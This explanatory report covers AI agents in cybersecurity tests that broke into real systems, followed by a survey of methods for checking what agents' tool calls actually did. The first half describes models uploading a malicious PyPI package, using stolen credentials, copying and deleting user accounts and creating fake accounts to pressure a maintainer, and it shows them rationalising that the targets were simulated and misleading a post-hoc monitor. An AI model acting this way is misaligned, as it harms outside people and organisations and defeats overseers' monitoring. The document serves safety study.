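| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Entered an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model couldn't find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Copied the company's user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account |
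| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The model's plan depended on a public website | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used login details from a system that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then recognised a real company and stopped |

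Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to register an account with PyPI, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed its package less than an hour after the upload, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so the package probably did less damage than it could have.

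Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found the Opus 4.6 case in a set of runs that the review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

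### An operational mistake or a fault in the models?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Anthropic had told the models that there was no internet, so they "arguably reasonably" took real systems for simulated ones. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't clearly show that something is wrong. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models stopped on its own, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases.

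In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic placed more of the blame on the models. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It also regretted its earlier statements about what the models had believed, which it had based only on what the models said.

The two accounts are compatible, since the harm required both the open connection and the models' behaviour. A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents. Believing the prompt was also reasonable at the start of a run, given that only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review ended in a break-in. But when a model found a working internet after being told there was none, either somebody had built an imitation for the exercise without mentioning it, or somebody had left a connection open by mistake. The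 second is much more common, so from that point the model had good reason to doubt the prompt.

The false statement also explains less than it seems to, because the two Opus models hardly used it. In the reasoning it wrote between actions, Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, whether or not they were real.

So far, almost all the evidence for the September account comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff. It does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early December 2026. In October, METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,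 Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers used only the risk report, not the incident records.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Anthropic's researchers relied mainly on reading the models' actions and written reasoning. To test what had caused a harmful action, they used replays, in which they cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, sometimes changed what the model had just read, and let the model continue from there many times.

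They also showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the record, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the rest.

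This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question and saw each output without the exercise around it. An agent that has reason to trust its operator should need more than one realistic output to change its mind, but the evidence from successive outputs should accumulate. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, and that each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Seven independent outputs are then enough to make a real system the more likely explanation.

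Mythos 5 avoided concluding that the internet was real by assuming that the simulation was more and more elaborate. After finding many real websites, it wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. A sufficiently elaborate simulation would explain any output, but somebody is unlikely to have built one for a single exercise, and every website the model found made this less likely.

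The researchers also interrupted the record at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250. It was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though the model had seen much more of the real internet by then.

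The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27%) than in ordinary answers (13%). When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5 "a lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%.

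Stronger evidence that the system was real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. The researchers replayed the moments just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs of a real system, such as details of genuine security certificates. With these signs, the model said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. In one replay it wrote that the site looked real, "or a very complete simulation", and that it was proceeding regardless.

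Only an unambiguous statement made a clear difference. When a tool's output included a line stating that the site was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. It was right to distinguish between real and simulated targets, but a model that has already mistaken the real internet for a simulation could easily do so again.

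A reminder of the rules also worked, but only for a short time. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one more turn of its own work, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern, so an instruction given at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

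It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it said about the simulation. The researchers used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence.

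The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the false claim, which the model had taken from the prompt, that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages and tool calls, it flagged about 50%.

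### A model that tested its surroundings

The internal research model took the question more seriously. After its target disappeared, it spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) working out whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence suggested that it was, but some pointed to a simulation, such as a missing well-known public storage folder and an implausibly fast reply. During the run, the model judged 31% of the pieces of evidence to be signs of a real system and 38% to be signs of a simulation, with the rest ambiguous or without a verdict. When a separate copy of the model saw each piece alone, it judged 66% to be signs of a real system.

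The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet, and it did so again in 75% of replays. Testing a claim is therefore not enough if the agent running the tests has a stake in the result.

This model later recognised a real company and stopped, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, but that turned out to be partly luck. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still have had a 57% chance of continuing after 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might never have stopped. It never stopped when the researchers changed the company's name to a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the systems were real.

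Letting the model give up without penalty made a great difference. In another set of replays, the instructions allowed it to end the task if the environment had failed and it could justify giving up. When the replay started at the point where its target went down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started at its deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. The early Opus 4.6 model had also tried to end its task after finding that its target was unreachable, and tried seven more times after that, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the exercise running.

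So the exercises themselves created some of the pressure, because a model that can neither solve a task nor leave it has a reason to believe whatever lets it keep working. When the researchers showed the research model only unmistakable evidence that the systems around it were real, it left those systems alone but always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

### A real target and an assumed permission

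Opus 4.7 identified its target as real during the attack, writing that it had found a real website and counted 433 "real app users". In replays, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real. It also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system, because the site was reachable from the exercise's network and shared the fictional target's name. When asked to weigh three explanations, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

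The researchers then varied what the model read just before it attacked.

| Added information | Accessed the company's systems at all | Made changes, scanned them or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

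More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model had already accepted that, but information about permission made a large difference. Unprompted, Opus 4.7 questioned whose system it was or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that nobody had.

So a correct belief about the setting is not always enough. Telling Mythos 5 bluntly enough that the internet was real would have helped, but Opus 4.7 needed to ask instead whether the system's owner had agreed.

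### How newer models behave

Anthropic also built simulated exercises with no permitted solution, to see whether other models would repeat the behaviour. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Some older models had even lower rates (Opus 4.7's was 22%), so Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than part of a steady trend.

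These figures are hard to interpret because every model that did something severely harmful had said, correctly, that at least part of the setting was fake. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but thought the people were bots. The newer models acted harmfully only when they said that the whole environment was a simulation. If a clumsily written message revealed that the setting was fake, the models' conclusion was sound, and the test doesn't show what they would have done to real people. The auditor was also looking for harmful behavior, which probably raised the rates.

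In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models a capture-the-flag exercise and deliberately let them use the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI found that this caused no real-world harm. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet and was still unsure in August how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

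AISI's researchers later recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. That is hard to explain as an innocent mistake about the setting. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

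Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave worse when its actions have real effects.

Training may also have taught the models to assume that their environment is simulated. Much of it takes place on imitation websites and computers, where a model is right to conclude that it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that conclusion to excuse something reckless or dishonest. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. The behaviour became less common as training went on, so the training doesn't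 seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic has not traced it to any one cause.

### Can an agent tell whether its surroundings are real?

The models in these incidents could see several signs of reality, but each of them also has an innocent explanation in a simulation.

| Sign | Why it suggests a real setting | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Valid security certificates | Outsiders can't easily forge a real authority's signature | A sealed network can use its own authority and make the agent's software accept it |
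| A huge range of working websites | Copying them would take a great deal of work | A language model can invent convincing pages on request |
| Names of existing companies | A fictional exercise has no need of them | Designers add real names to make an exercise realistic |
| Strangers who react | Nobody scripted them | A program or a language model can play them |
| Realistic delays | Distant computers take time to answer | A simulator can add a delay |

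The signs of a simulation are no more reliable. A reply may be fast because a nearby machine had cached it, and a folder may be missing because its owner deleted it. Mythos 5 decided that its surroundings were staged partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, which were genuine, and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The date was an especially poor clue, because developers always release a model after its training data ends, so a model in the real world should expect to see a date that seems to lie in the future.

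Several signs together can still make one explanation much more likely. A test designer could easily produce a convincing certificate, but adding thousands of working websites and a live payment page would take a great deal of work. An agent should therefore judge the signs together and ask who would have built all of them, and why. The research model did something like the opposite. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it admitted in some answers that it had demanded impossibly strong evidence for reality while accepting evidence for a simulation at face value.

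However, no observation can rule out a perfect simulation, for the same reason that the house robot could not tell its world from the mirror world. So an agent that treats its surroundings as fake until somebody proves they are real will never have to stop treating them that way.

### Acting as if the effects are real

The agent can't be certain whether it is in a simulation, so it has to decide which mistake it would rather make. Holding back in a simulation means failing an exercise, but attacking in reality harms people who never agreed to take part.

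Under the act, check or abstain rule, an agent that would do 100 times as much harm in a real setting as it would gain in a simulated one should act only if the chance that the setting is real is below about 1%. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but it is hardly extreme when the gain is a made-up secret and the loss is a break-in. Mythos 5 put the chance of a real setting at 5%, and then at 1 to 2% when pressed. Opus 4.7 gave a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Even these biased estimates were too high to justify the attacks under the rule.

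The calculation depends on the estimated probability that the setting is real, and a model biased toward continuing can always argue that estimate down. This is a reason for the agent to follow a simpler policy of treating the setting as real whenever an action would seriously harm outsiders if it were. The policy also weakens the motive for biased reasoning. Concluding that PyPI was simulated allowed Mythos 5 to continue. Under the policy, it would have had to treat PyPI as real anyway, so it would have gained nothing from that conclusion.

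A model that acts as if its effects are real can still carry out some attacks. Human security testers routinely break into real systems with the owners' written permission. A model that attacks the machine named in its exercise can reasonably claim the same permission, whether or not the machine is real, but that permission doesn't cover putting malicious software in a public registry or deleting a stranger's account. Before each step, the model should check whether the step would be acceptable in a real setting, given what the operator is entitled to allow.

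Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, already contained similar advice. It says that when Claude meets an obstacle in a task, it should be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, consider what would be at stake if it were real, and err on the side of caution. Claude may also report that it can't do the task. Anthropic wrote the document for its generally available models, so it may not have covered the research model. Mythos 5 did think about the stakes, though. Early in its run, it wrote that an upload to the real registry would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated. Advice to consider the stakes doesn't help if the agent can still convince itself that they aren't real, which is an argument for deciding in advance what the agent should do, whatever it comes to believe about the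 situation.

The policy also protects against operators who lie. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and had got into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing, and had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves. They claimed to have permission, not that the targets were simulated, but either claim can make a harmful action look acceptable, and either is easy to make falsely. If a model would attack anything that its instructions described as a simulation, criminals could use it against real targets by describing them that way.

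An honest operator can reduce the problem by relying more on instructions and less on descriptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim that became false when somebody misconfigured a machine. Worse, it gave the models an argument that whatever they could reach was not the internet. The instruction still applies if a model finds an open connection, although the scope reminder's effect faded, which suggests that operators would have to repeat the instruction.

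### What suspicion costs

Testers have good reason to put models in fictional settings. If a model refuses to attack an imaginary company because the company might be real, it will look bad at hacking when it may only be cautious. The developer could then release it with too few safeguards, and a user who got around its caution would have a much more capable attacker than anyone had expected.

The filters that Anthropic leaves off during such tests are an example of indiscriminate suspicion. When Anthropic ran them on the records of the three main incidents, they would have blocked every one. But they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done anything wrong, probably because of the exercise's instructions, and they would have ended a fully sealed exercise just as quickly.

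Demanding proof that a setting is fictional would also disrupt ordinary work. Programmers test payment forms with made-up card numbers, companies rehearse emergencies, and novelists ask for help with imaginary crimes. An agent would never get the proof it demanded, because it is as hard to prove that a setting is fake as to prove that it is real. The narrower policy would still allow most of these requests, since a made-up card number does no damage on a real payment page and an imaginary burglary in a novel harms nobody. Requests like "delete the test database" are more difficult, because the action would be a disaster if the description were wrong.

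Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, where the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. There were weak signs that this made the model lazy. Anthropic trained a second version without those tasks and also penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake, and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

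A later experiment continued training from a midpoint of Mythos 5's training with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The improvement was worthwhile, but the scenarios were simulated and a language model did the scoring. The decision also shows how the drawbacks of caution can get too much weight, because users notice unnecessary questions every day, while the harm from a question that wasn't asked may not appear for months.

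Much of the remaining downside depends on how testers design their exercises. Anthropic now asks its partners to state which targets and actions are in scope, to confirm that the challenge has a solution, and to verify before every test that the network is sealed. A cautious model can then show its full ability on the named targets without deciding what is real. If a test requires the model to attack a software registry, the testers can build one and name it as a target.

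That permission is still only a statement, and it would be dangerous if the listed address led to the real registry. AISI therefore holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that people reading the results still count harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure when the model explains that it was only a simulation.

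## How can an agent check what its actions did?

Five kinds of check can provide evidence about what an action does. The host's developer can read a tool's code before anyone uses it, or try the tool on dummy data. The agent or its host can check the target just before acting, read the result back afterwards, or compare the whole environment before and after the action.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows what each check can find. Its `write_file` tool is described as writing text to a file, but the code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics service, which could reveal something about a company's private software.

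| Check | What it needs | Cost | What it shows about `write_file` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | The code that will really run | Seconds for a simple scan, more for a full analysis | Both effects, but not which file a particular call will change |
| Try the tool in isolation | A copy of the tool, dummy data and a sealed machine | Set-up, and a new trial for each version | Both effects, if a test call triggers them |
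| Check the target before acting | Read access to the target | Milliseconds | Whether the folder exists |
| Read the result back | A way to query the target | Extra calls and sometimes a wait | Whether the file contains the right text |
| Compare snapshots | Copies of everything monitored | Storage, and no other changes in the meantime | Whether any other file changed |

The last three checks would all miss the message to the metrics service.

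### Reading the code

DCIChecker uses a language model to check whether a tool's code matches its description. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, instead use a conventional program analysis that gives the same result every time. It follows the code from where a call arrives to any library function that writes files or uses the network, then produces a summary. In the summary for `write_file`, the text can affect both a file and a network message. The tool's server sends this summary to the user's application, which compares it with the user's policy. If the policy forbids network use while the agent handles private code, the application blocks the call.

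The agent supplies the file path when it calls a tool, so the tool's code alone doesn't show which file the call will change. An analysis that allows for every possible path would have to reject harmless calls too. The Brown group therefore asks the tool's developer to wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox, which compares the actual path or address with limits sent with the call. The code analysis then confirms that the developer has wrapped every such operation and that nothing in the code can alter the limits.

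The researchers replayed three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version, under four set-ups.

| Protection | Harmful versions blocked | Harmless versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three scenarios show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail with other tools. The researchers also assumed that the right policy was already available. Their prototype analyses only Rust code, and they expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use. The analysis stops wherever a tool passes work to a shell command, a database or a web service. With a remote server, the user also needs proof that the server runs the code that the prototype analysed.

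### Trying the tool on dummy data

Testers can run the tool on an isolated machine with planted files and fake passwords. A test program calls the tool with ordinary and hostile inputs, while the operating system records which files the tool opens or deletes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. The testers can compare this record with the tool's description. If the tool deleted a file and returned only "ok", the deletion would still appear in the record.

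*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared this kind of trial with a keyword scan of the code on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scan flagged two, and the trial flagged all nine. The seven that the scan missed were written in JavaScript, which it could not read, so the result is little evidence about code reading in general. Five of the servers received exactly the same risk score from the trial, although their faults ranged from outdated software to planted instructions, so the monitor may have reacted to something that all these servers do. The test set contained no harmless servers, so the trial's false-positive rate is unknown.

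A trial can also test for one kind of effect. The system in *My Credentials, Please* (2026) plants dummy credentials, calls file-handling tools with arguments an attacker might choose, and checks whether the tools reach files that their stated purpose doesn't require. It found two flaws in a server for the version-control program Git, and both were added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

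A trial shows only the behavior that the test calls trigger. A tool may behave differently when it gets a large file, runs a month later, or detects a test machine. Planted data also doesn't suit every tool, because some rely on outside services that testers can't control, as *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) points out.

The provider may also change the tool after the trial. *ProbeID* (2026) checks for this by repeating a set of test calls and comparing the responses with a trusted record of the tool's earlier responses. If somebody had already tampered with the tool when the record was made, the tampered version will pass the comparison.

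### Checking the target just before acting

Many mistaken actions depend on a false assumption, such as that a file exists, which a program can test in milliseconds. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested such checks on 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. About a fifth were valid commands from a public collection of examples. The rest contained a made-up program name, a syntax error or an option that the program doesn't have. The checker uses the shell to test whether the program exists and the syntax is valid, then looks for each option in the program's help text.

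| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists (baseline) | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax is valid | 50.0% | 0% |
| As above, and options appear in the help text | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| As above, but ignoring ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the false alarms occurred because the checker failed to read all of the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when one of the first two checks fails, and only warning about options. The improvement from 10% to 7% is partly due to the test's design, because none of the planted errors used the ambiguous kind of option that the last version ignores.

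False alarms would also make up a larger share of the warnings in ordinary use. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands are invalid. The last version would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 67 valid ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. That is tolerable if a warning adds one step to the agent's work, but less so if it interrupts a person.

Althoubi also studied how a program applies an agent's edits to code, using 640 edits to Python files. When an edit named line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, the program changed the wrong lines without reporting an error in 99.1% of cases. When the edit quoted the exact text to replace, the program either found that text or rejected the edit. A stricter program, which also rejected ambiguous matches, made one unnoticed error in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed,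 compared with 98% for a program that accepted approximate matches.

Real agents make similar mistakes. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and found that 44% contained at least one call based on a false assumption about the workspace, such as that a missing file existed. Its checker lists a call's assumptions and tests them against the actual files. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of the checker's alarms were correct, and its overall score implies that it caught about 72% of the faulty calls. It lets a call proceed when the check is inconclusive, which keeps false alarms low but explains some of the misses. In a test on 79 tasks, the warnings reduced running time by 15.8%, and the agent solved as many tasks as it did without them.

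The target can still change between the check and the action. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) tests for this weakness with 66 tasks. Three countermeasures used together, one of which merged the check and the action into a single tool, reduced the rate of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

These checks also show only that the agent can carry out an action as written, not that the action is wise. The `terraform destroy` command that deleted Grigorev's course platform was a valid command for an installed program, so it would have passed Althoubi's checker.

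### Reading the result back

After an action, the agent can test a postcondition, a statement that should be true if the action worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of recording an invoice, where the postcondition is that a row exists with the right invoice number and amount. A check that looked only for a row would pass even if the service had left that row half finished.

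The verifier returns "true" if the postcondition holds, "false" if it doesn't, and "unknown" if the evidence is inconclusive. When a call times out, the program around the agent waits and then runs the verifier. It stops if the result is "true", repeats the call with the same idempotency key if "false", and waits longer if "unknown".

The third answer matters when an update appears late. Suppose an agent asks a service to activate a customer's account. The service does so after one second, but its reply gets lost. The agent can only read a copy of the database that may be up to 30 seconds out of date. The service guarantees that it acts on a request within five seconds of the agent sending it, or not at all.

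| Seconds after the request | Status in the copy | Verifier's answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Inactive | Unknown | Wait |
| 20 | Inactive | Unknown | Wait |
| 40 | Active | True | Stop |

A verifier without the third answer would have returned "false" after 10 seconds, and the agent would have repeated the activation, perhaps sending the customer a second welcome message. If the copy had still shown "inactive" after 40 seconds, "false" would have been correct, because any change made in the first five seconds must appear within 35 seconds. If either time limit were missing, the verifier could never safely answer "false", as with the unanswered payment.

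Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with a small Gemini model and two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. The baseline agent retried after an error without checking anything or using a key. They ran each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times, for a total of 300 runs. The table shows the results at the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out and 25% of updates appeared late.

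| Task | Success, baseline | Success, verified | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The verified agent also had idempotency keys, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification. A separate test on the customer task comes closer to doing so: an agent that verified but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full method and 58% for the baseline. Retrying could fix a failure, but it could also create a duplicate.

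The paper doesn't report how often the verifier gave a wrong answer, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. The written postcondition for the customer task covers only the account's status and activation date, so sending the customer two welcome messages wouldn't violate it.

A larger gap is that the method runs the verifier only when the service's reply is unclear, and accepts a clear "success" without checking. It therefore misses silent failures, in which the service reports success but the effect is wrong or missing.

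Giving an agent a way to verify every outcome helps, but some models make much better use of it than others. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested three models on the same tasks with and without such a feature. The feature reduced false final claims by 27.8 percentage points on average, but the effect differed greatly between models.

### SilentGuard

One reason for such differences may be that agents see evidence of a problem and carry on anyway. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied this in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, using services that ignore part of a request but report success. They first tested 15 public research databases, and 11 did this for at least one plausible mistake in a request. Given a misspelled filter, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

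Their system, SilentGuard, tests each answer by asking the service related questions. Suppose a catalogue contains 100 tumour samples, of which 60 passed quality control. The number of tumour samples that passed plus the number that didn't pass must equal the number of tumour samples:

$$60 + 40 = 100.$$

If the service ignores the quality filter, it returns 100 for each of the first two questions, which add up to 200 instead of 100. The check reveals this error even when nobody knows the right answer. If a result fails twice, the harness (the code that runs the agent's tool calls) removes the number and accepts only a count that has passed the check or a statement that the count cannot be determined.

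Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on 36 counting tasks, with six kinds of planted fault and with no fault.

| What happens when the check fails | Wrong answers, with faults | Correct answers, without faults |
|---|---|---|
| No check (baseline) | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The agent gets a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The agent gets a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
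| SilentGuard withholds the number | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had almost no effect. Agents became less confident and often mentioned the warning, but usually reported the number anyway. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to warnings, but GPT-5.6 Luna still gave a wrong answer in 63% of faulty runs that included a warning.

SilentGuard reduces wrong answers mostly by not answering. With faults present, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of calls were faulty, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an unprotected agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. SilentGuard is probably the better choice for an agent that books a hospital's blood supplies, but not for one that collects rough figures for a blog post.

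False alarms were rare in these tests. Accuracy did not fall when there were no faults, and the sum came out right for all 25 correct queries that the researchers sent to live databases. The sum can come out wrong for a correct answer if the service can't process the word "not", or if the totals change between queries. SilentGuard also learns rules from past responses, but these give more false alarms, so it uses them only for warnings.

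The 1.7% applies to faults that the sum can reveal. On six new kinds of fault, the harness without a model reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. In a test on nine real databases, the researchers gave agents documentation that misnamed one filter. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. A much simpler check, which rejects any filter missing from the database's published list, did equally well by itself.

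### Comparing everything before and after

A read-back covers only the effects that somebody thought to ask about, which is why the evaluator in the coworker case missed the duplicate payment. Comparing the complete payment records would have shown nine new payments instead of eight.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades agents on 224 office tasks by comparing data from before and after the agent works. The tasks use copies of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar, with each service's contents stored in a database. A program copies every table before and after the task, then sorts the differences into rows added, deleted and changed. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and add a tag to the correctly filed one, so the program checks for one deletion and one change.

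Let $\Delta$ be the set of all differences, $E$ the differences the task calls for, and $F$ those that the program ignores, such as new timestamps. The run is clean if

$$\Delta \subseteq E \cup F.$$

This resembles the condition for a complete declaration, $A \subseteq D$, but with the task's expected changes in place of the provider's description. The agent scores zero for the task if even one difference is unexplained, however much of the work it did correctly. The best of nine models, DeepSeek-v3.2, passed 76% of the tasks without documentation.

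The comparison can find side effects that nobody anticipated, but only in the tables it covers. Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications and analytics because the agent can't see them and they don't matter for grading, but a notification sent to 500 colleagues would matter to the agent's user.

The method also works best in a copy that nobody else is using. On a company's live calendar, the differences would include every meeting that other people moved in the meantime. The host would have to work out which changes were the agent's, perhaps from a log, and the log might be wrong. But few users can make such a copy of a bank's or an airline's database.

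### When are two checks better than one?

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. But if both checks read the same faulty source, they miss the same faults, and the second check adds nothing.

Most pairs of checks are somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors:

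$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With two error rates of 10%, the results are:

| Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

The middle two correlations come from their study of 15 open models judging whether statements were true. They trained simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Mixing families only slightly reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, mixing families slightly increased that share. The accuracy of the individual checkers mattered about as much as the correlation, so replacing a good checker with a worse one from another company can cancel the benefit.

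A second model was more useful in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), where reviewers looked for planted errors in code and documents. Pairs of reviews found 56.7% of the errors when one review was by a different model, and 42.7% otherwise.

Adding more checks of the same kind brings diminishing returns. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that most errors that survive the early checks are ones that later checks also tend to miss. In an extreme case, if every checker catches the same 90 of 100 faults and misses the other 10, twenty checks leave the same 10 faults as one check.

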